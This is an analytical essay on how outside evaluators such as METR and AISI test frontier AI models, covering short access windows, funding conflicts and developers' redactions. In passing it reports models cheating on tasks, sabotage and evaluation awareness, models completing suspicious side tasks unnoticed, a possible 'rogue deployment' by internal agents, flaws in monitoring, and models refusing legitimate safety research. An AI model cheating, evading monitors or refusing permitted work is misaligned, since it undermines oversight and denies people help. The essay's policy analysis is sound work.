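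AISI acknowledged that this awareness complicated its results, that the model might sabotage research only very rarely, and that AISI had tried a limited number of scenarios. It published a narrow finding with these caveats, whereas Apollo thought its evidence was too weak to support any finding. Both choices are defensible, and they suggest that a short window is most harmful when the first results cast doubt on the tests themselves. Three days can be enough to run existing tests, but not to address such doubts. Evaluation awareness is a hard problem, so more time might not have given Apollo an answer, but it would have allowed Apollo to look for one.

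### What causes the delays

The best-documented cause is that developers finish their models late. METR kept a log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

| Date (November 2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 | METR received an early checkpoint |
| 5 | METR received a version with visible reasoning and sent OpenAI its assurance checklist |
| 7 | METR received another checkpoint |
| 10 | OpenAI answered the most critical questions on the checklist |
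| 11 | OpenAI told METR to treat the checkpoint of 7 November as final |
| 12 | OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests |
| 14 | METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report |

METR collected the results in its report after the 12 November warning, except where the report clearly refers to an early checkpoint. The evaluation nominally took two weeks, but only two days passed between the warning and the preliminary report.

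Giving evaluators earlier access would help, but Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change a lot in the 20 business days before its release, so the evaluator may end up testing something too different from the released version. Both GPT-5.5 checkpoints that SecureBio tested differed slightly from the model OpenAI released, so SecureBio planned to rerun its tests on the released model. AISI tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final version.

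Early checkpoints are still useful for preparation. METR manually reviewed many of the failed runs of an early GPT-5.1-Codex-Max checkpoint and found that some tasks were broken or ambiguous. Excluding seven problematic tasks raised its estimate of the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. An evaluator can do this work before the final checkpoint exists, then repeat the most important tests on the final version. That seems better than waiting for the finished model and testing it in a hurry.

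Elicitation and careful checking are also slow. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used an AI monitor to look for cheating in 385 runs. The monitor flagged 27, and METR's staff read these and judged that 14 were real cheating. Counting the 14 as failures lowered the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. METR also examined whether OpenAI's own agent software would bring out more of the model's ability. Its preliminary finding was that it would not, but infrastructure problems kept METR from using exactly the same tasks, so it didn't complete a fully fair comparison during the assessment.

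An evaluator short of time may have to use tools built for a different model. METR had access to GPT-4.5 for seven days and tested it with agent software optimised for o1, according to a copy of METR's post on the Longterm Wiki. The idea that METR would have built something better with more time is only an inference, but it fits Charnock and colleagues' account of what evaluators can't do when access is short.

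Another cause is that evaluators run out of tasks that are hard enough. In November 2025, METR still thought its tasks could measure better models than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. To estimate roughly how much better, it considered a hypothetical agent that matched the best agent it had ever tested on each task. That agent's time horizon was about 10 hours, which METR considered biased upward because it combined the tested agents' luckiest results. Seven months later, METR's shaky estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours on a revised but overlapping set of tasks. METR had said in November that it had very few tasks that take a person more than 20 hours and was building more.

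METR's reports document this shortage of tasks, but the claim that it delays results is an inference. An evaluator whose tests are too easy can publish an uncertain result on time, or build harder tests and publish later. Building harder tests can take much longer than any access window in the table. Zero Energy took five months to build, though this didn't reduce AISI's time with the model.

Competition between developers probably also shortens testing windows. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes companies racing each other to market and repeats a complaint that developers demand "razor-thin" turnaround times from evaluators. The complaint comes from a 2025 work led by Conrad Stosz of Transluce, so it represents one side of the argument. But Anthropic itself described the outside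 testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as having "fairly short notice" and a "very rapid turnaround", as quoted by miclchen. Charnock and colleagues also note that short windows make it easier for developers to meet release deadlines. None of this proves that a rival's launch shortened any particular test, so the link to competition is an inference in individual cases.

There is less evidence on how contract talks affect timing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant access to non-public information through bespoke contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing of an assessment. It is reasonable to guess that negotiating a new contract for each test delays access more than using a standard one, but this is not a documented delay.

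Talks about what to publish could delay a report further. According to METR's log, it sent OpenAI its preliminary report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 14 November and published the final version on 19 November. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text, so their review took at most five days, and METR may have spent some of that time finishing its own work.

In a second case, it is harder to tell whether talks about redaction delayed publication. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might carry out sabotage, for METR to review. METR (2026) published its review on 12 March, 29 days after the date of the version it had reviewed and 35 days after the model's launch. The review covers Anthropic's redactions as well as its argument, but the 29 days include the time METR needed to read and assess the report and write the review, so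 they can't all be attributed to talks about redaction.

### What a delay costs

METR's time horizons allow a rough estimate of how much the best models improve between the end of testing and a report's publication. METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report appeared on 19 May 2026, 64 days after its testing ended on 16 March. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months, or about 122 days, it grows by a factor of 2^(64/122), or about 1.4, in 64 days. When the report came out, the best models could probably handle tasks about 40% longer than the models METR had tested.

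Growth over 64 days depends on which trend is right. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found its measurement of the model compatible with both the long-run doubling time of seven months and the more recent one of four months. A doubling time of seven months would mean growth by a factor of about 1.2 over 64 days. METR (2026) later estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which would mean a factor of about 1.6.

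These figures describe the field as a whole. The model METR tested doesn't improve before the report is published, and the field advances in jumps as new models are released, so the real gap on any given day may be zero or much larger. A 40% longer time horizon also doesn't mean 40% more danger. The growth is modest compared with the measurement uncertainty. When METR revised its tasks and testing infrastructure in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, more than two months of progress at the four-month rate.

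The publication lag matters more when added to the delay before access. If a developer uses a model internally for 60 days before release, as METR assumed for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the outside report comes out 64 days after release, the public learns of the model's abilities about four months after the developer's staff started using it, which is a full doubling at the four-month rate.

METR tried to deal with this by publishing a forecast with its measurement. It estimated a range of growth rates for OpenAI's models and a range of possible time horizons for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and it moved the starting point back by 60 days to allow for internal use. It took the 97.5th percentile of the resulting range as its worst case, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR judged that a time horizon of even 20 hours would be too short for the catastrophes it was considering, so a reader could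 rely on its conclusion for about six months, as long as progress stayed on trend.

A forecast like this makes a late report less harmful, but it can't be used to predict a sudden breakthrough, as METR said. It is also hard to check afterwards. METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was 11.3 hours, which was below the worst case for April, but its confidence interval ran up to 40 hours.

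Results that come too late for one model may still improve the next. AISI told Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused some legitimate requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic's staff hadn't noticed this problem in their own work, but they reproduced the refusals and set out to reduce them in Claude Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's test, the refusal rate fell from around 60% to 14%. AISI's separate test showed a smaller drop, from about 60% to 26%. Waiting for the next model works well when the flaw is only an annoyance, but if the flaw is a dangerous ability, people could misuse the first model long before the developer fixes the second.

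### Reports that came out quickly

Some outside reports reach the public on time, on the day the model launches. METR finished testing o1-preview on 9 September 2024 and published its report three days later, on launch day. Its GPT-5 report also came out on launch day, six days after the preliminary results. METR's report on Claude Opus 5.5 is dated 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic launched that model, according to Reuters.

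Other METR reports took much longer. Its report on GPT-4o is dated 7 August 2024, 86 days after the launch, and its report on Claude 3.7 came out on 4 April 2025, at least five weeks after Anthropic released the model. METR was the evaluator in all of these cases and OpenAI the developer in several, so outside testing does not always lead to long publication delays.

Publishing quickly has drawbacks when evaluators get little time with a model. METR was able to publish on o1-preview within three days, but it had had access to the model for only six. AISI took 18 days to report on GPT-6.2 Astra. If the field's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 11% in 18 days. That seems a small loss if evaluators spend the time checking their results.

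A report published on launch day gives customers and governments an account other than the developer's, but too late for them to object to the launch. Before then, only people who have seen the preliminary results can act on them. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, those people included OpenAI, which received METR's preliminary report five days before the final one became public.

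## Why do evaluators accept the developer's terms?

Evaluators accept short testing periods and limited information mainly because their alternatives are worse. They can decline to take part, wait and test the public version, or, if their contract allows, tell the public what the developer withheld. Where no law gives them access, a developer can refuse the next test without giving a reason.

Developers have not always offered access. In *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, Stein-Perlman (2024) saw no sign that METR had received special access since its earliest tests in the first half of 2023. By September 2024 METR was testing o1-preview before release, so the gap seems to have lasted about a year. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's early work as informal pilots. Companies had given it computing credits and some non-public access, but no formal arrangement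 committed them to do so again.

Refusing a developer's terms does little to stop a release. Apollo withheld a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 for lack of evidence, not in protest, but Anthropic launched the model anyway. A developer can also invite a few other experts instead and still say that outsiders tested its model. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* points out that external red-teaming generally involves several experts who each spend about 10 hours with a model, whereas specialist evaluators may have spent 10,000 hours building their tests.

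Testing public models without an invitation carries risks too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* presents a 2024 open letter whose signatories asked AI companies for legal and technical protections for good-faith research. Researchers would have little need for these protections if they could count on the companies to tolerate their work.

Evaluators accept the developer's terms because doing so gets them information they can't get any other way. Four companies provided METR with internal models and information for its pilot Frontier Risk Report. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge. Tests on public models could not have supported that conclusion.

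In return, METR keeps a lot of information secret. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. A serious leak could end METR's access at several companies at once. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key to public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems, but METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

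Developers also need something from evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It wants evaluators to see this information and report their conclusions publicly. That helps Anthropic only if people trust the evaluator, so a well-known one such as METR has some leverage. In October 2026 Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's publications, while SecureBio still needed Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. A month earlier, the blogger SE Gyges had objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. That is true of any voluntary arrangement, though revoking this one after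 such public promises would embarrass Anthropic.

### Who pays for outside tests

A developer that also pays the evaluator has a second way to put pressure on it. The main kinds of support differ in who can withdraw them:

| Support | Example | Who can withdraw it | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | METR | The donors | Donors may have a stake in a developer |
| Government budget | AISI | The government | Political priorities may change |
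| Fees from the developer | Accenture's work for Anthropic | The developer | A harsh report may cost the evaluator its contract |
| Free tokens or computing credits | METR | The developer | The evaluator may come to rely on them |

Commercial evaluators can also raise money from investors. Vals AI, a startup that builds benchmarks for industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026, according to CNBC (2026).

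### METR's finances

METR combines several of these sources, but it has not accepted funding from AI companies and accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. It also can't accept donations made by frontier company employees or at their direction. Its supporters include foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and AISI. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

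In August 2026 METR reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. Its contributions for all of 2024 were $13.6 million, according to a tax filing that CNBC consulted. Commitments differ from money received, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but METR can clearly do without a developer's money more easily than it could two years earlier.

METR uses significant amounts of free tokens from AI companies for research, engineering and evaluations, but the saving on a single test can be small. AISI's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would have cost about $2,000 at the median cost of $168 a run. METR could afford many such tests on public models, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model that the developer doesn't want it to test.

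METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its assessments. In one disclosure, quoted by SE Gyges, METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Staff also move between METR and AI companies. Joe Benton had just joined METR from Anthropic when Xataka published its profile *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* in September 2026.

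People who leave a developer may still own shares in it. Barnes, METR's chief executive, previously worked at OpenAI and has described how hard it was to get rid of her equity. She could sell only intermittently, and OpenAI did not allow her to donate it, so in 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to give away 80% of it. Hiring from developers brings in people who know how the models work, so an evaluator that avoided these conflicts entirely would lose expertise.

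Donors can have conflicts too. In September 2026 the Substack author Kevin Bass alleged that METR depends on money tied to Anthropic shares belonging to the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and that the money reaches it through two grantmakers, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the allegation without checking whether it was true. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit, and the head of Coefficient Giving said that the shares had not gone to his organisation.

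METR's public list of supporters names neither grantmaker, but the list is incomplete and gives no amounts. Epoch AI, another AI research nonprofit, lists donations of $70,000 or more on its *Support us* page, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Similar figures for METR would make claims like Bass's easier to check. Even a proven link would show only that a donor had an interest in Anthropic's success, not that METR had changed a finding because of it.

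### Anthropic's payments to Accenture

Anthropic has a much more direct financial relationship with Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) assigns the work to Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, and Anthropic funds it. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, but that figure is not the price of the evaluations.

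Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture to help large companies adopt Claude. Accenture planned to train 30,000 consultants for this and had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Publishing a serious flaw in Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's consulting business, even if its evaluation fee were safe.

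A group of evaluators published an open letter against such ties, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted. More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed it on 18 September, the day Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter sets three minimum conditions: frontier companies should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with them, and its pay should not depend on its findings.

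These conditions would allow a developer to pay a fixed fee, so Anthropic's direct funding does not by itself break them. Nothing public suggests that Accenture's pay depends on what it finds. The joint business group is the problem, because it is hard to see it as anything but significant commercial business.

Anthropic's main reason for paying is that someone has to do so now, given the "importance and urgency" of the work and the lack of a settled system for funding independent evaluation, both of which it cited. In the long term, it wants the money to come from pooled or government sources, an idea it had already put forward in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Until then, it plans to use different evaluators under different funding arrangements, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*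 reported. Anthropic also said that Accenture would bring to the evaluations its knowledge of how businesses use AI in practice, though that knowledge comes from the same consulting work that creates the conflict of interest.

The agreement is also non-exclusive, so Anthropic can add other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers. A firm with many clients depends less on any one of them. In October Anthropic published its own criteria for independence, under which an evaluator may not hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it could plausibly meet the criterion on financial dependence but fail the open letter's stricter condition about other business.

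### Does payment bias the findings?

Most of the evidence that payment biases findings comes from other industries. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites research showing that conflicts of interest in financial audits systematically shifted findings in favour of management. Its main example is Arthur Andersen, which audited the US energy company Enron, earned millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud. Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict, because the companies whose bonds they rate usually pay them.

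Andersen's conflict of interest at Enron came from its other business with the client, so the case is closer to Accenture's position than to that of an evaluator paid only for a test. But financial auditors check accounts against established standards, and AI evaluation has few of these. An evaluator has to decide which tests to run, how hard to push the model and how to treat cheating, and these decisions could hide bias more easily than a set of accounts could. However, other researchers can repeat some tests once a model is public, so an evaluator that gave a false result would risk exposure.

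There is less evidence about AI evaluation itself. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a blog post on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that private organisations that test models with secret questions may have conflicts of interest when leading AI companies are their clients. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in an interview with CNBC whether an evaluator would lose business after an unfavourable report. Andrew Freedman of Fathom warned in the same CNBC report that evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue could start "rubber-stamping", although Fathom promotes government-licensed evaluators and so is not a neutral source. These arguments about incentives are plausible, but they don't show that a paid evaluator has given a more favourable result than an unpaid one would have.

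Under its programme, Anthropic pays Accenture, while METR uses its own funding. If both publish findings about the same model, readers may be able to check whether Accenture's are consistently milder. The comparison would be rough, since the two may differ in their access, skills and questions.

METR's record is some evidence that unfavourable reports do not lead to a loss of access. In March 2026 METR reported that a staff member had spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Seven months later, Anthropic gave METR employee-like access. OpenAI likewise named METR as an embedded assessor in November, after METR had helped to document the Hugging Face attack and the flaws in OpenAI's monitoring.

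So criticism does not automatically end a relationship. But these companies had agreed to the exercises in advance and could fix the vulnerabilities. A finding that a model was too dangerous to release would hurt a developer much more, and METR's record contains no case that shows whether a relationship would survive one.

A worrying result about a model's abilities may even be good for its developer. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that AI companies have used somewhat frightening capability results to their advantage. A report that a model is very good at hacking, for example, also advertises its capability. Inviting the evaluator back after such a report therefore doesn't necessarily show that a developer has much tolerance for criticism. The developer's response to evidence that its safeguards or internal controls failed is a better test, so METR's reports on monitoring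 are more informative here than METR's capability measurements.

### What unpaid evaluators still depend on

Refusing a fee removes only one way a developer can influence an evaluator. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could still review and edit the summary, as Tom's Guide reported. METR approved the final text. It had no fee to lose by rejecting an edit, but it had a strong interest in testing Anthropic's next model.

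Evaluators also depend on the developer's employees, who can explain internal systems and point out problems that an outsider might miss. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. CNBC reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and public evidence does not settle who is right. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators could lose useful information whatever the reason for the dismissals, even with independent funding.

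### A pooled assessment fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose to break the financial link between a developer and its evaluator. Frontier companies would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, to which philanthropists could also contribute, and the fund would choose and pay the evaluators. An evaluator could then publish a harsh report without losing a fee from the company it criticised.

In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie suggested that each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital expenditure on general-purpose AI. Leading companies' capital expenditure then ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so contributions would be roughly $10 million to $50 million. They compare this with the average audit fees of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. Anthropic's planned investment with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, four times the largest of these contributions. The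 investment covers more than assessments, but it suggests that a leading developer could afford to contribute.

Deciding who controls the fund would be harder. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum bring its founding members together and provide the first money, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. An independent nonprofit would then run the assessment fund, with input from industry and civil society. There is a precedent for this, since an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, initially managed the AI Safety Fund. Independent management is also meant to ease antitrust concerns, which can arise when competitors pool resources.

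The fund would decide who qualifies as an evaluator, based on criteria such as red-teaming experience and good internal security. It would also approve evaluation methods and rotate evaluators who work with a single company so that they don't become too close to it.

Under this plan, the companies being assessed would help create the body that selects their assessors, because the Forum represents developers. An independent manager would reduce that problem but not remove it if the companies could stop contributing whenever they disliked the results. Industry would also have a say in the criteria for evaluators and could use them to keep out its critics. A binding levy or several years of money paid in advance would protect the fund better than annual voluntary contributions.

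Under the formula, a developer that rents its computing power could pay much less than a rival that builds data centres and trains a similar model, because the renter may have little capital expenditure of its own. Total spending on computing might be a fairer basis.

Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that long partnerships can be more efficient than rotating evaluators. A new evaluator needs time to learn a developer's systems. Freedman estimates that there are a few dozen evaluators worldwide, so there are few replacements, especially in specialised fields such as biosecurity.

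Pooling the fees would also not stop an evaluator from doing other business with the developer. If a common fund had paid for Enron's audits, Arthur Andersen could still have earned consulting fees from Enron. The fund would need a rule like the open letter's condition on commercial ties. Such a rule would probably disqualify Accenture from assessing Anthropic.

The money would not guarantee access either. Koivula and Tlaie say that evaluators must have enough access, and they want sanctions for companies that retaliate and a protected channel for reporting interference. A voluntary fund would have trouble enforcing those sanctions. Unless a contract or a law required access, a developer could pay its full share and still refuse to let the fund's evaluator test its next model.

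## Who publishes the findings, and what can the developer remove?

An evaluator with enough money and access may still not be free to publish its findings. In early 2023, METR's predecessor at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran pilot evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was also no formal expectation that the results would influence the models' release. METR has since asked people not to describe the pilots as audits.

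The public learned something about ARC's work from GPT-4's system card, where OpenAI described it, and from METR's online list of evaluations, which has an entry on GPT-4 and Claude from 17 March 2023. But ARC could not have insisted that the public be told.

A nonprofit's findings can now take several routes to the public (government institutes have their own arrangements), or never get there:

| Route | Example | Who chooses the words | Who sets the date | What the developer can remove |
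|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary in the system card | ARC's test of GPT-4 | The developer, sometimes with the evaluator | The developer | Anything |
| Evaluator's own report, after company review | METR on GPT-5 | The evaluator | The evaluator, once the developer has approved the text | Confidential details and, legally, conclusions that depend on them |
| Public review of the developer's risk report | METR on Anthropic's reports | The evaluator | The evaluator, once the developer has cleared the text | Confidential details and, in early 2026, the whole review |
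| Private report with a public version | Frontier Risk Report | The evaluator | The evaluator | Its own non-public information |
| No publication | Possible under the 2023 terms | Nobody | Nobody | Everything |

An evaluator can avoid these limits only by working without the developer, which METR rarely does. Of the 22 evaluations and risk assessments on METR's list, which runs to September 2026, METR marks 19 as partnerships and three as having no company involvement. Those three cover the Chinese model families DeepSeek and Qwen.

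### Summaries in the system card

Developers sometimes disclose the limits of an outside test when they summarise it. In GPT-4's system card, OpenAI said that ARC had not been able to fine-tune the model and had not had the final version, which was better at solving problems. OpenAI added that no one could reliably judge the model's riskier abilities until ARC had tested the final version with its own fine-tuning. METR later quoted this passage to show how limited its early work had been.

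The developer's account can be clearer than the tester's. When a reader asked which version of GPT-5 METR had tested, Sato agreed that METR's report should have specified the version, but added that OpenAI's system card was clearer about it.

When the developer publishes the findings, the evaluator's reservations appear only if the developer includes them. METR's test of Claude Mythos Preview seems to have reached the public mainly through Anthropic, since METR's list has no separate report on that model. According to an unofficial page of notes titled *METR*, the model rediscovered four of five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning task, compared with two of five for Claude Opus 4.6. The notes also say that the model judged the quality of ideas poorly, did too little to test its hypotheses and drew overconfident conclusions. Anyone who read only the first result would think the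 model was a much better researcher than METR did. An evaluator can reduce this risk by helping to write the summary, as Apollo did for Claude Opus 4.6.

### OpenAI's review of the GPT-5 report

METR published its own report on GPT-5, but OpenAI reviewed it first. Sato listed what METR removed:

- details and specific wording of the assurance checklist
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
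- some context about the interim report that METR gave OpenAI on 1 August 2025.

He said that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as robust formal oversight.

That may well be right, but the redactions made it harder for readers to check the conclusions. The wording of the checklist matters because METR's confidence depended partly on the answers. For example, OpenAI said it had not directly trained GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning. Readers who can't see the question don't know whether METR also asked about indirect pressure, such as rewards that happen to favour innocent-looking reasoning.

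METR published a similar checklist less than three months later, in a review of Anthropic's safety case. This time it could print the full questions but not Anthropic's answers, whereas with OpenAI it could summarise the answers but not print the exact questions, so readers can't compare the questions with the answers in either case.

METR described OpenAI's terms in its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026), and the terms hardly changed between the two. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR and OpenAI informally agreed that these teams would check for confidential information and intellectual property and would not judge METR's conclusions about risk. METR said the review had not led it to change any conclusion, takeaway or tone. It could also publish any part of the evaluation that relied only on information that had since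 become public.

OpenAI's legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information went further than this understanding. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR could have measured the time horizon again on the public model and published the result. But OpenAI could have blocked METR from publishing its view that the model had probably not hidden its abilities, because that view rested partly on OpenAI's private answers. The conclusions OpenAI could block were therefore among the most useful, since outsiders couldn't reproduce them.

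### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025, Anthropic tried a different arrangement, in which the developer makes the argument and the evaluator criticises it publicly. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and one by METR, which had seen the unredacted text.

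Anthropic asked METR to comment on the redactions as well as the argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged them on four points:

- **Scope:** what kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether the reasons it gave were sound.
- **Balance:** whether it had weighed its own interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency.
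- **Materiality:** whether anything it had removed mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions relatively small and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. The redactions covered technical details such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ between generations. METR agreed that competitors could benefit from this information.

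Only one group of redactions was material to METR's assessment. Anthropic's argument relied partly on the claim that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor. To support that claim, Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. METR thought it appropriate to keep the figure secret but recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed. The final report states that METR received the estimate.

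*Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praised this as a great way to publish risk reports without leaking sensitive information, and credited METR with verifying Anthropic's claims. METR itself claimed less, saying that it could not directly verify the effective compute estimates and had managed to interview only one employee to check Anthropic's answers to its checklist, though it found no substantial inconsistencies in that interview. METR could therefore assure readers that Anthropic had described the hidden passages accurately, but it couldn't offer the same assurance that everything in them was true.

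METR's questions uncovered one mistake. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic revised parts of its report, and METR described the episode in its review. Anthropic checked METR's text before publication under the nondisclosure agreement and changed nothing, including the account of the mistake.

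### Criticisms that disappear before publication

A developer can also remove a criticism legitimately, by fixing the problem. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with Anthropic's report, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic had addressed many of METR's points, and METR had added some new ones. The public got a better report but could not see how weak the draft had been, so readers had less evidence of how well Anthropic assesses risk without outside help.

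In 2026, METR changed its practice and published two reviews of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, one of the version it received on 11 February and one of the revised version of 3 March. METR raised two fewer significant issues and six fewer minor ones in the second review. It recommends the first review because it covers the report as Anthropic originally wrote it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also marks issues that METR dropped after Anthropic sent it private information, though it doesn't always explain how that information resolved them. In one case METR was able to disclose more. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's real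 performance was probably lower. METR published this and said it was now slightly less worried about the result but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

Anthropic made five redactions in the public version of its report, attributing four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR noted that one of the four passages contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive, and that Anthropic could have published some information from one redacted passage with little downside. METR otherwise agreed with the redactions. Anthropic also had METR reword one minor point in its review because the original wording revealed too much about how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

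A review of redactions covers only what the developer has marked as missing. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included other information it had shared in private correspondence. This limit mattered more in METR's next review, published in May 2026, which covered Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). That part of Anthropic's report had no redactions, but it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised. METR did not review the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons.

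Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews but didn't use it. It also allowed METR to say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if a blocked review never appeared. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) states that METR aims to limit company review to redactions, and in October 2026 Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's publications.

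Someone also has to arrange an outside review of a risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi (2026) pointed out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could request an external review of the company's August 2026 report but had not done so. METR later reviewed two sections of the report and published its findings on 20 October and 5 November.

### The Frontier Risk Report, step by step

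METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covered four companies at once and gave METR more editorial independence than its earlier work with developers. METR described the process:

1. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public information.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. It could have the rest removed or made anonymous.
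4. Until it gave that approval, a company could leave the pilot for any reason without METR telling the public.
5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date. This was a courtesy and not a request for approval, though METR made minor edits in response to their comments.
6. METR published the report on 19 May with a statement about redactions.

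METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months. It said its broad access had let it reach its conclusion without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

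No company could approve or reject the whole report, but each could withhold its own evidence or withdraw. If a fifth company had joined, received an alarming private report and withdrawn, readers would not have known. Being able to leave without readers knowing may have made it easier to recruit companies that feared a bad result. It also means that the companies in the published report could be safer than the group that started.

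In its redaction statement, METR said that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, "except where explicitly noted in the report". METR judged importance itself and acknowledged that this was subjective. The companies also removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark these removals. Readers therefore have METR's assurance that the missing details would not have changed its conclusions, but they see less of the supporting evidence than METR did.

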